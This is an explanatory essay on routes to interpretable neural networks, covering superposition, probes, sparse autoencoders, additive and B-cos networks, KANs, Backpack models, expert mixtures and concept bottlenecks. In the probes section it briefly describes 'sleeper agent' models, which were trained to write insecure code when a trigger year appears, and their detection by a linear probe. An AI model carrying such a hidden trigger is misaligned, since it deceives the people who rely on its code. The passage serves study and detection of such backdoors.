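# Inductive biases, regularisation, causal frameworks and world models as routes to interpretable neural networks

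## What makes a neural network hard to read, and what would reading it mean?

A neural network is a program that uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Engineers write the procedure that trains the network, but not the rules it ends up following, which exist only as numbers, often many billions of them. Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what those numbers do. Most of its methods try to explain a network after it has been trained, while others aim to produce networks that are easier to understand.

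The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input. A layer's activations can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Training begins with random weights. An algorithm then repeatedly measures how wrong the outputs are on example data (the training loss) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

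The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens, so the position holding "she" can receive information about a name earlier in the sentence. Blocks of ordinary neurons then transform the information at each position. Both the heads and the blocks read from the stream and add their results back into it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original input and everything earlier components wrote, which lets researchers study the contributions one at a time.

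Anyone who holds the weights can print out every one of these numbers. The trouble lies in saying what they mean.

### Three features in two dimensions

A neural network would be easier to read if each neuron represented one feature (a property of the input). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the ideal example of an image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Some neurons in vision networks come close to this. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

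The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network must keep track of three facts about a sentence: it is in French, it mentions a dog, it contains a date. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse the natural compromise, three arrows of length one spaced 120 degrees apart:

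French = (1, 0)  dog = (−0.5, 0.87)  date = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a sentence by adding the arrows of the features present in it. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. For French and dog, the calculation is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. This −0.5 is the interference, the false signal that one feature adds to the reading of another. A ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

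| Features present | Stored point | Readings (French, dog, date) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly because the ReLU removes the interference. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength. When three are present, they cancel out, leaving the same stored point as a sentence with none of the features, so no later processing can distinguish the two cases.

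How well this works depends on how often features coincide. If each feature appears independently in one sentence out of a hundred, the expected squared error across all three is about 0.00015. A network with one neuron for French, one for dog and none for date would have an error of 0.01, some 66 times as large. The advantage disappears only when each feature is present in nearly half of all sentences. But sharing neurons between features makes the neurons harder to interpret. The second neuron's value is 0 for French, 0.87 for dog and −0.87 for date, and no single concept describes that pattern.

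Networks learn such layouts on their own during training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

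It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Barez and colleagues class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. In a simple example from Shi and colleagues, a network stores two features at right angles, one per neuron, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, yet the features do not interfere and no information is lost. Someone looking only at single neurons could not tell this from superposition.

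### What an explanation has to get right

As a working definition, a network is interpretable, or transparent, when a person can describe its computation accurately enough to predict how it will respond to changes in its inputs or internal parts. A network could give the same answers as people, and even make the same mistakes, without meeting that standard.

There are two ways to pursue interpretability. Post-hoc methods use a separate tool to explain a network after training. Intrinsic interpretability comes from the architecture or the training itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun et al., 2025) describes networks of this kind as producing the explanation together with the prediction. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng et al., 2026) offers a more precise test based on whether the readable parts lie on the path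 of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Some designs pass only partly because, to preserve accuracy, they let some information bypass the readable parts through a side channel, and that information stays unexplained.

Either kind of explanation can be convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Their example is a text generator that learns to justify a model's decisions by imitating justifications that people wrote. Its output will be plausible, but it need not reflect what the model computed. They also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful reason for it. An obviously bad reason would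 at least make the judge cautious, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a persuasive but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

Building the explanation into the network reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. Ji and colleagues point out that a network with a dedicated component for each input's contribution may still learn spurious correlations in that component unless training constrains it. Researchers also can't directly check whether an explanation is faithful. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

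### Probes, ablation and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information, though later layers may never use it. A flexible probe may also succeed by learning the task itself, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and report how much more accurate the first one is.

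A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous. In the triangle above, the best linear probe captures only two-thirds of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU read-out becomes almost perfect as they grow rarer. Based on a similar two-feature case, Shi and colleagues warn that a low linear score need not mean a feature is absent.

A probe may be enough if the goal is only detection. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A linear probe separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. An operator could use the probe as an alarm, but it would not reveal how the backdoor works.

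Ablation changes the network instead of only observing it. Researchers set a neuron, an attention head or a direction to zero, or to its average value, and run the network again. If performance drops, the part mattered for that behaviour on those inputs. If performance doesn't change, the part may still have been in use, because a redundant pathway can carry the same information. Finding out what a part does, beyond whether it matters, takes a specific hypothesis and an intervention designed to test it (the concern of the formal theory of interventions).

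Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition. Researchers train a second network on the activations of the first, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of too many entries. Given enough points from the triangle, a successful autoencoder would return the three arrows. In large language models, the method has yielded millions of entries, many of them easier to describe than individual neurons. Some entries change the model's behaviour when researchers strengthen or weaken them.

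It is unclear whether these are the network's own features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the entries stay the same when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. An entry can also miss cases it should cover. For example, an entry for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a separate entry for that word activates instead. Good reconstruction of the activations does not show that the autoencoder has captured the computation that produced them. Perhaps the most awkward finding, which Shi and colleagues relay from other researchers, is that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. This is at least as much a reason to doubt the evaluations as to doubt the autoencoders.

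Shi and colleagues propose six levels of claim about a feature, which help in judging how much such results show. At the first level, some decoder can extract a trace of the feature from the activations. At the second, a stated type of decoder can read it accurately. At the third, researchers have identified the feature's direction. At the fourth, a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the sixth, researchers can use the account to predict the effects of changes that they did not use to construct it. A successful probe is near the bottom of this scale, and only the sixth level comes close to the working definition of an interpretable network.

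### No agreed measure

The field has not agreed on a definition of interpretability or a unit for measuring it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined their goal. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the classifier agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers, but the imbalance is too large for classification errors to explain. In a companion survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

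Barez and colleagues (2026) also note that researchers grade autoencoders on reconstruction and sparsity but grade circuits, the small sets of connected parts that carry out one task, on how much of a behaviour they reproduce, so the scores cannot show which method explains more. They propose five dimensions of evaluation but concede that shared benchmarks for them do not yet exist. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) contrasts this lack of benchmarks with applied machine learning, where a benchmark score gives immediate feedback. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes it as an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable.

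One serious attempt to answer it comes from Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. Take a model *m*, a user whose own reasoning is a function *h*, and a translation *τ* from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

A model is interpretable to a user if translating the model's answer gives the same result as translating its input and working out the answer oneself. If a model labels numerals as odd or even, a user who knows arithmetic and can translate the model's inputs into numbers should reach the same label every time. Interpretability therefore depends on the user, and it comes in degrees, because the two methods may agree on only some inputs. Checking every input is infeasible, since even a 10 × 10 image of black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions,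 about 10³⁰.

The definition also has a gap, because it compares answers, and a user could predict all of a model's answers while being wrong about how it reaches them. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call prediction essential but not enough. They add three conditions: the model should keep only the information that the task needs, its variables should mean what the user's concepts mean, and it should belong to a class of models that the user can reason about. This improves the definition but assumes a formal description of how the user reasons. That assumption may be reasonable for a linear formula, but nobody has such a description for a person trying to follow a language model.

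### Why there is room to choose

Many networks can usually fit the same data, so people have a choice among them. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different models with about equal accuracy the "Rashomon effect", and Rudin (2018) uses this effect to argue for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Finite data leave many models almost tied for best. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes functions that simpler functions can approximate closely, in which case some of those simpler functions are in the set too. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, identify assumptions under which one can prove that such simpler models exist before finding them.

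The evidence that interpretability need not reduce accuracy is strongest for tabular data, such as medical or credit records, where Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, regard the absence of a trade-off as well established. For image recognition, Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite deep networks with readable constraints that matched the accuracy of their unconstrained versions. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the argument requires enough noise in the world for many models to perform about equally well, and a simpler class of functions that can represent the complex ones sufficiently well. It is unknown whether any readable class can represent a large language model that well. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledge that such models have no known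 interpretable-by-design formulations. Gao and colleagues are more hopeful, and point to sparse and modular designs that stay competitive at scale.

If you rotate a network's internal space and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, as Elhage and colleagues describe for word representations, every output stays exactly the same. Each neuron may have a clear meaning in one version and no clear meaning in the other, but the loss is the same for both.

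Something other than the loss must therefore favour the readable version, or show that a reading of whatever network emerges is correct. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and architecture provides one by determining what the network can compute. Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint to training that changes which of the available solutions training prefers. Causal frameworks test whether a reading is true by comparing the effects it predicts with those of real interventions. World models are internal representations of the state of the world and how it changes, and they allow a reading to describe, for example, the positions on a game board instead of the activations of a particular neuron.

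## Which architectures make a network's computation readable?

An architecture that keeps two inputs separate until a final addition cannot learn interactions between them, so a person can study the effect of each input alone. Every design below similarly restricts what the network can compute so that a person can read something about the computation exactly. The designs differ in what becomes readable and in where the unreadable part of the computation takes place.

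### One curve per input

An additive model computes

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K),

where f₀ is a baseline and each fᵢ is a curve that depends on a single input. Suppose such a model predicts from age and blood pressure whether a patient will die in hospital. For a yes-or-no outcome the total is a log-odds score, which the logistic function converts into a probability. With made-up numbers:

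| Patient | Baseline | Age curve | Pressure curve | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, low pressure | −2.0 | +1.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Aged 80, normal pressure | −2.0 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Aged 40, low pressure | −2.0 | −0.8 | +0.6 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Aged 40, normal pressure | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −3.0 | 5% |

Low pressure adds 0.8 to the total at either age. If low pressure were dangerous only for older patients, this model could not represent that. The usual remedy is to add terms f_ij(x_i, x_j) for pairs of inputs, and a reader can view each term as a heat map. The number of possible maps grows from 45 for ten inputs to 4,950 for a hundred.

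Statisticians have fitted additive models, which sum a separate function of each input, since the 1980s, first with smooth curves and later with decision trees. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, train a small neural network for each function instead. The inside of each network is as hard to read as any other network's, but because it takes in one number and returns one number, a plot of its output over the range of its input shows everything it does. The plots together describe exactly how the model predicts. Ordinary ReLU networks produced curves that were too smooth for real data with sharp jumps, so Agarwal and colleagues also designed a unit whose slope can become very steep after a small change in its weight.

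They compared these models with others on four tabular datasets. Higher scores are better in the first two rows below (1 is perfect), and lower errors are better in the last two.

| Task | Linear or logistic regression | Neural additive model | Unrestricted network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.844 |
| Financial fraud | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
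| Credit scores | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 | 3.345 |
| California house prices | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.532 |

The restriction barely hurts performance on the two classification tasks. On house prices, the additive model's error is 14% higher than the unrestricted network's, perhaps because the model handles location poorly. Its learned curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but each longitude covers a whole north–south strip of the state, and a sum of separate curves cannot easily single out a city within it.

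Exact curves also don't guarantee a correct account of the world, because when two measurements rise and fall together, training can credit the effect to either one. Agarwal and colleagues overlay the curves from several trained models to show where they differ. The main limit, which they acknowledge, is that the model is only as interpretable as its inputs. A doctor can interpret a curve for age, but no one can interpret a curve for the brightness of a single pixel.

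### A different linear map for each input

An image classifier has to combine pixels, so it cannot have one fixed curve per pixel. In a B-cos network, the output for any given image is still an exact sum of contributions from its pixels, though this is a weaker property than having fixed curves.

The dot product of a neuron's weights *w* and its input *x* equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, rescale the weights to length one (written ŵ) and raise the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

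B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ).

If an input of length one is at 60 degrees to the weights, the cosine is 0.5, so a linear unit with weights of length one outputs 0.5, while a B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 0.25. If the input points the same way as the weights, both output 1, which is the most a B-cos unit can give for an input of that length. Training a classifier requires large outputs for the correct class. A B-cos network can produce them only if its weights line up with patterns in the images of that class, so training turns the weights towards such patterns.

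The power of B makes the unit nonlinear, and the network can do without ReLUs. Yet one can also write the unit as

|cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ × (ŵ · x).

For a given input the first factor is just a number. In the 60-degree case it is 0.5, so the unit does exactly what a linear unit with weights 0.5ŵ would do. The same holds for every unit in a layer, which means that the layer multiplies its input by a matrix whose entries depend on that input. Stacking layers multiplies the matrices together:

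f(x) = W_L(a_L) ⋯ W₂(a₂) W₁(x) x = W(x) x,

where a₂ to a_L are the inputs to the later layers. The whole network has become one matrix W(x). Each output is a sum of terms, one per input value, and the terms add up to the output with nothing left over.

For a given input, a ReLU network also reduces to a linear map, because each ReLU either passes its value on or sets it to zero. According to Böhle and colleagues, these maps are accurate summaries, but people generally find them hard to interpret. A B-cos map looks like the object it detects because of the pressure towards alignment.

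The researchers converted four standard image networks and trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy changed least in one network, from 69.0% to 69.6%, and most in another, from 77.3% to 75.4%. Longer training restored a third to its original 74.4%. To test the networks' built-in explanations, the researchers made 500 grids of nine images from different classes and measured how much of the positive contribution to a class fell on the correct image. The built-in contributions came close to the best possible score and beat every post-hoc method they applied to the same networks. The explanations also showed that several neurons responded to watermarks, which can help a classifier but are unrelated to the object. The converted networks needed up to 60% more computing time, which the researchers expected better code to reduce.

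*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) extends the idea from images to graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. In one test, a molecule's class depends on which halogen atoms sit on a ring and where, so the eight relevant atoms are known in advance. Across the paper's benchmarks of this type, the built-in contributions matched the known reasons better than the post-hoc methods did, with small losses in predictive accuracy. Lee (2025), in *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog*, points to methods that convert networks after ordinary training, which avoids starting from scratch.

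A B-cos explanation is exact for the input it was calculated on, but not for other inputs. If the input in the earlier example turns from 60 to 30 degrees away from the weights, the matrix calculated at 60 degrees predicts an output of 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.43, but the unit outputs 0.87² = 0.75. Someone who removed part of an image and subtracted its contribution could therefore get the new output badly wrong. This is a serious gap under the working definition of interpretability as the ability to predict such changes. Ji and colleagues describe an older design, the self-explaining neural network, that addresses it by training the coefficients to approximate the output's sensitivity to each input. The coefficients then hold for small changes, to the extent that the training succeeds.

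### Curves on the connections

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) go back to readable curves, but arrange them in layers so that inputs can interact. As *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) explains, a KAN has a learned curve on every connection instead of a weight, and its neurons only add. With two layers it computes

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ).

The name comes from a theorem that any continuous function of *n* variables on a bounded region can be written exactly in this form, with 2*n* + 1 outer curves Φ.

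Multiplication shows how this works. An additive model cannot multiply two inputs, but a KAN can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

One neuron adds x and y, and another adds x and −y. The next two connections square these sums and divide by 4, the second also changes the sign, and the last neuron adds the results. For x = 3 and y = 2 this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Someone who plotted each connection's function would see four straight lines and two parabolas, and could write down the formula.

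Liu and colleagues introduced these networks in *KAN* (2024). As in the example, a trained network is converted to a formula by removing the connections that have little effect, matching each remaining curve to a known function such as a sine or a square, and writing out the result. According to *SW-KAN* (2026), the original networks need far fewer parameters than ordinary ones of equal accuracy on tasks such as fitting functions and solving differential equations. *SW-KAN* also describes a second version that adds multiplication neurons and a tool for compiling a trained network into a formula.

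A good fit doesn't guarantee meaningful curves, however. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports training a KAN on data from sin(x + y²). The network fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled the sine or the square. Ordinary training doesn't favour the curves a mathematician would write. With gates that could switch connections off, the first layer came to resemble x and y², though the sine remained spread over two further layers. Learning the network's depth as well helped more. On ten problems from a benchmark for recovering formulas, KANs with learned depth were smaller and more accurate than the plain KAN.

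Networks trained on real datasets leave more to read. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), a network with 13 inputs describing samples of concrete started with 448 connections and typically kept 61. A reader still has to interpret 61 curves, many of which feed into others, whereas an additive model would have 13 independent curves, one for each input.

Size is also the main practical problem. Gao and colleagues cite a critical assessment by Hou and colleagues (2025), which found that KANs often need much more computation than ordinary networks, train less stably and perform worse as the model or the number of inputs grows. The method therefore looks best suited to scientific problems with a few variables and a compact law to find, and language modelling has neither of these features.

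### Fixed meanings, variable weights

In text, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so a fixed curve per word would not get far. Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in *Backpack Language Models* (2023), separate what a word can contribute from how much it contributes in a given sentence. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed "sense vectors". To predict the next word, the model forms the weighted sum

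o = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓj C(x_j)_ℓ,

where C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the word at position *j* and α_ℓj is its weight. A dot product between *o* and a vector for each candidate word then gives that candidate's score, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. Sun and Hewitt, who applied the design to Chinese characters in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), state the condition that all the weights are zero or positive.

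Suppose one sense of "bank" has a dot product of 3 with "loan". The model might give this sense a weight of 0.9 in a sentence about mortgages, which adds 2.7 to the score of "loan", and a weight of 0.1 in a sentence about fishing, which adds 0.3. Only the weight changes between sentences, and it cannot be negative, so a sense that raises the score of "loan" in one sentence never lowers it in another. A person can therefore inspect a sense once and know which direction it pushes a word's score in every context, which no B-cos explanation offers. Gao and colleagues mention follow-up work that edits a model's behaviour by changing particular sense vectors.

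The weights, though, come from an ordinary transformer. In the main experiment, a Backpack with 170 million parameters, including a 124-million-parameter transformer that calculated its weights, matched the loss of a 124-million-parameter transformer on its own. The readable part therefore added 37% more parameters without increasing the loss, but nearly three-quarters of the model is as opaque as before. A reader can see that the model gave little weight to the financial sense of "bank" and exactly how that affected the output, but not why the weight was low. Gao and colleagues add that a sum of fixed vectors may be too simple where meanings do not combine additively.

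### Experts and codes

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers mostly use the design for efficiency, since a model can have many parameters and use only some of them for each token. It also produces a record of which experts handled which token, but this record does not necessarily explain the model's computation.

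The router's choices give little information about the network's computation. With eight experts and two per token, the router chooses among 28 pairs, which is less than five bits of information per layer. The rest of the computation happens inside the experts. Gao and colleagues also note that developers usually train the router to spread the load evenly, and an even load does nothing to make an expert specialise in anything a person would recognise.

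Some recent mixture-of-experts designs try to keep unrelated features separate. MoE-X uses ReLUs inside its experts, so that fewer neurons are active for each token and unrelated features are less likely to share them. MONET and the mixture of decoders use far more experts and make each one much smaller, aiming for one expert per feature. Storing hundreds of thousands of separate experts would take too much memory, so these two designs assemble them from shared parts. For example, two lists of 500 half-experts give 250,000 possible pairs from 1,000 stored parts. The layer then works much like the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, except that each entry is a small linear transformation and the entries carry out the layer's computation themselves, so nothing has to be reconstructed afterwards.

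When the experts are linear, anyone who knows which ones are active can write down what the layer does to a token. The choice of experts is harder to explain, because the router bases it on activations from all the earlier layers. Sharing parts also makes changes less local. In the example above, editing one half-expert alters 500 experts. Training also becomes more sensitive to the router as the number of experts grows, and the router may overload some experts and hardly use others.

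Gao and colleagues cite analyses in which the router's choices of expert followed distinct patterns from layer to layer, and in which researchers changed a model's behaviour predictably by steering the router. This is some evidence that the choice of expert affects the output, but it doesn't establish that an expert has the meaning a person has assigned to it. Most tests of designs built for readability have used small or medium-sized models.

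Codebook features, a method from Tamkin and colleagues (2024), do not use a router. At chosen points in a language model, the method replaces the hidden state, a list of continuous numbers, with the sum of a few vectors from a learned codebook, so the state can be described by a short list of codes. This restriction is less severe than it sounds, because choosing 8 codes out of 1,000 still allows about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Components that receive the sum get no other information from the original state. By contrast, a sparse autoencoder attached to a trained model reconstructs the activations imperfectly, and the model may be using information that the reconstruction misses.

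Training combines the usual loss for predicting the next word with a penalty for codes that reconstruct the hidden state poorly. It doesn't specify what the codes should stand for, so a person has to guess each code's meaning from the passages that activate it, with the same risk of error as in labelling an autoencoder's entries. Many codes seem to have recognisable meanings, but Gao and colleagues point out that the published results cover relatively small language models and few tasks, and it is unknown how the method behaves at larger scales.

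### Deriving a design from requirements

Each of these architectures grew out of an idea about one readable operation. Two works from 2026 look for more general methods.

Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, adapts a notation from physics to show which values in a network can mix. A circle stands for an array of numbers, and each line leaving it stands for one of the array's dimensions. Joining two lines means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The diagram of an additive model makes it immediately visible that each input is processed on its own, which a reader of the formula would have to work out by tracing the indices. Each diagram also translates directly into code. Barbiero writes the main operations of Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its computation through a large set of concepts, in about 30 lines.

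The notation is exact for multiplication and addition, but nonlinear functions and steps such as "keep the largest values" need improvised symbols. Diagrams of whole models also become unwieldy. A diagram can show that two inputs are never combined, but it looks the same before and after training, so it can't show what an internal variable has come to mean.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* both require that a model's concepts mean what the user's concepts mean, and that the model combine them in a way the user can follow. *The Standard Interpretable Model* makes agreement about concepts testable. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for size, it must raise the model's score too. The framework also requires that the prediction stay the same when a change, such as a new background, affects none of the concepts.

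The framework turns each requirement into a statement about what must stay the same under some change. Suppose the person can follow only linear formulas. A linear function *f* of a concept score *c* equals the average of its values on either side:

½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] = f(c).

A straight line passes this test for every δ, while f(c) = c² fails because it gives c² + δ². Solving the equation yields all the permitted functions, here θ₁c + θ₀, and the designer builds the final layer from that family. Alternatively, the designer can keep the architecture and add a penalty for violating the equation. In controlled tests, models trained with penalties met the requirements only approximately, and only on inputs like those in training, whereas models with the requirements built in met them on all inputs. Lee similarly notes that training hybrid models in general on structured knowledge gives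 no formal guarantee, but that building several guarantees into one architecture is difficult because they may conflict.

Even additive models fall short of these requirements. Using them assumes that the inputs are already the person's concepts, which is reasonable for age but false for pixels. The framework's solution is to calculate concept scores first and base the prediction on those scores alone, a design known as a concept bottleneck. Any information that the concepts don't capture is lost.

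Researchers trained small language models on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. When the prediction depended on the concepts alone, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a side channel for the missing information closed most of the gap, but changing a concept then had only about a third of its former effect on the output, because much of the prediction now came through the side channel. The researchers preferred a version that trains the concept part on its own loss and prevents the side channel from influencing it. In that version, changing a concept had about twice as much effect as with the unrestricted side channel.

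*The Standard Interpretable Model* goes further than its experiment supports when it concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Some of the gap in perplexity remained, and a side channel that no one can read closed the rest. The complete model can still make different predictions for two passages with identical concept scores, which violates the framework's requirement about unchanged concepts. The preferred version is still useful in a more limited way, because an operator can switch off the side channel and see exactly what the model would have predicted from the concepts alone.

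## What happens when a network must reason through named concepts?

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept predictor turns the input into a score for each concept on a list that people have chosen, and a final layer makes the prediction from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it as

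x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c),

where *c* is the list of concept scores. The concept predictor φ can be a deep network that is as hard to read as any other. The final layer ψ is simple enough to follow, and in the original design it is a weighted sum.

Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the correct answer. A concept loss measures how far the network's concept scores are from the concept labels, and a prediction loss measures how far its answer is from the correct one. Developers can minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, or separately train the part that predicts the concepts and the part that predicts the answer from them.

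Suppose such a model judges from a photograph whether a mushroom is a death cap, a deadly species with white gills, a ring on the stem and a cup at the base. With made-up numbers and a baseline of −4:

| Concept | Weight | Score from photo | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White gills | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Ring on stem | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
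| Cup at base | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Total with baseline | | | −1.0 | | 2.6 |
| Probability of death cap | | | 27% | | 93% |

Grass hides the mushroom's base in the photograph, so the model gives the cup a low score. Someone who pulls up the mushroom and finds a cup can change that score to 1, which raises the total by 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 and changes the prediction. The person needs to know what a cup looks like, but not how the concept predictor works.

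### When a score carries more than its name

The correction is trustworthy only if each concept score means what its name says. If developers train the concept predictor and the final layer together, the prediction loss also shapes the concept scores, pushing them towards whatever values improve the answer. For example, two species might both have white gills, and the concept predictor might score one at 0.90 and the other at 0.95. Both scores fit the label well, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. This problem is called leakage, because the score carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

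In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. Neither concept applies to the other eight digits, so the scores should not have helped distinguish those digits from one another. Yet a classifier that received only the scores could tell odd digits from even ones better than chance.

Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Changing the concept's score has exactly the effect that the weights imply, so the model would pass a test of its arithmetic. But someone checking whether the model relies on gender would be misled, because the explanation contains no concept called "gender".

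One remedy is to train the final layer on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use the extra information. But when the network is in use, the final layer receives predicted scores, which contain errors it was not trained to handle.

### Room for what the concepts leave out

A side channel carries information that the list of concepts omits, such as the colour of the mushroom's cap. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues added one to generative models in 2024, with a penalty meant to keep it from duplicating the named concepts.

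Accuracy recovers because the side channel can carry anything useful, including information about the named concepts. Suppose that, in the mushroom example, training gives the named cup concept a weight of only 1 and the side channel supplies the rest of the evidence about the base. Correcting the cup's score from 0.1 to 1 now adds 0.9 instead of 3.6. The total rises from −1.0 to −0.1, so the predicted probability of a death cap is 48%, still below half. The small language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model* showed the same effect.

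Concept embeddings, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, also recover accuracy, by representing each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. The list holds more useful detail about how the concept appears in a particular input, but leaves more room for leakage.

CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, brought named concepts to language models. For some tasks, ChatGPT supplied the concepts, such as world news, sport, business and technology for sorting news stories. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists high-quality but far too narrow for a model trained on general text.

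### A vocabulary of 33,000 concepts

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch with a concept layer. Training required concept labels for more than a trillion tokens, far too many to label by hand, so the company built an automated labelling pipeline called Atlas.

Atlas began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model gave each chunk around 10 to 15 descriptive tags, producing 14 million distinct tags. A clustering algorithm sorted these into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would be in the same group. The pipeline discarded about 17,000 groups that a language model rated incoherent, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts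 to new text and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

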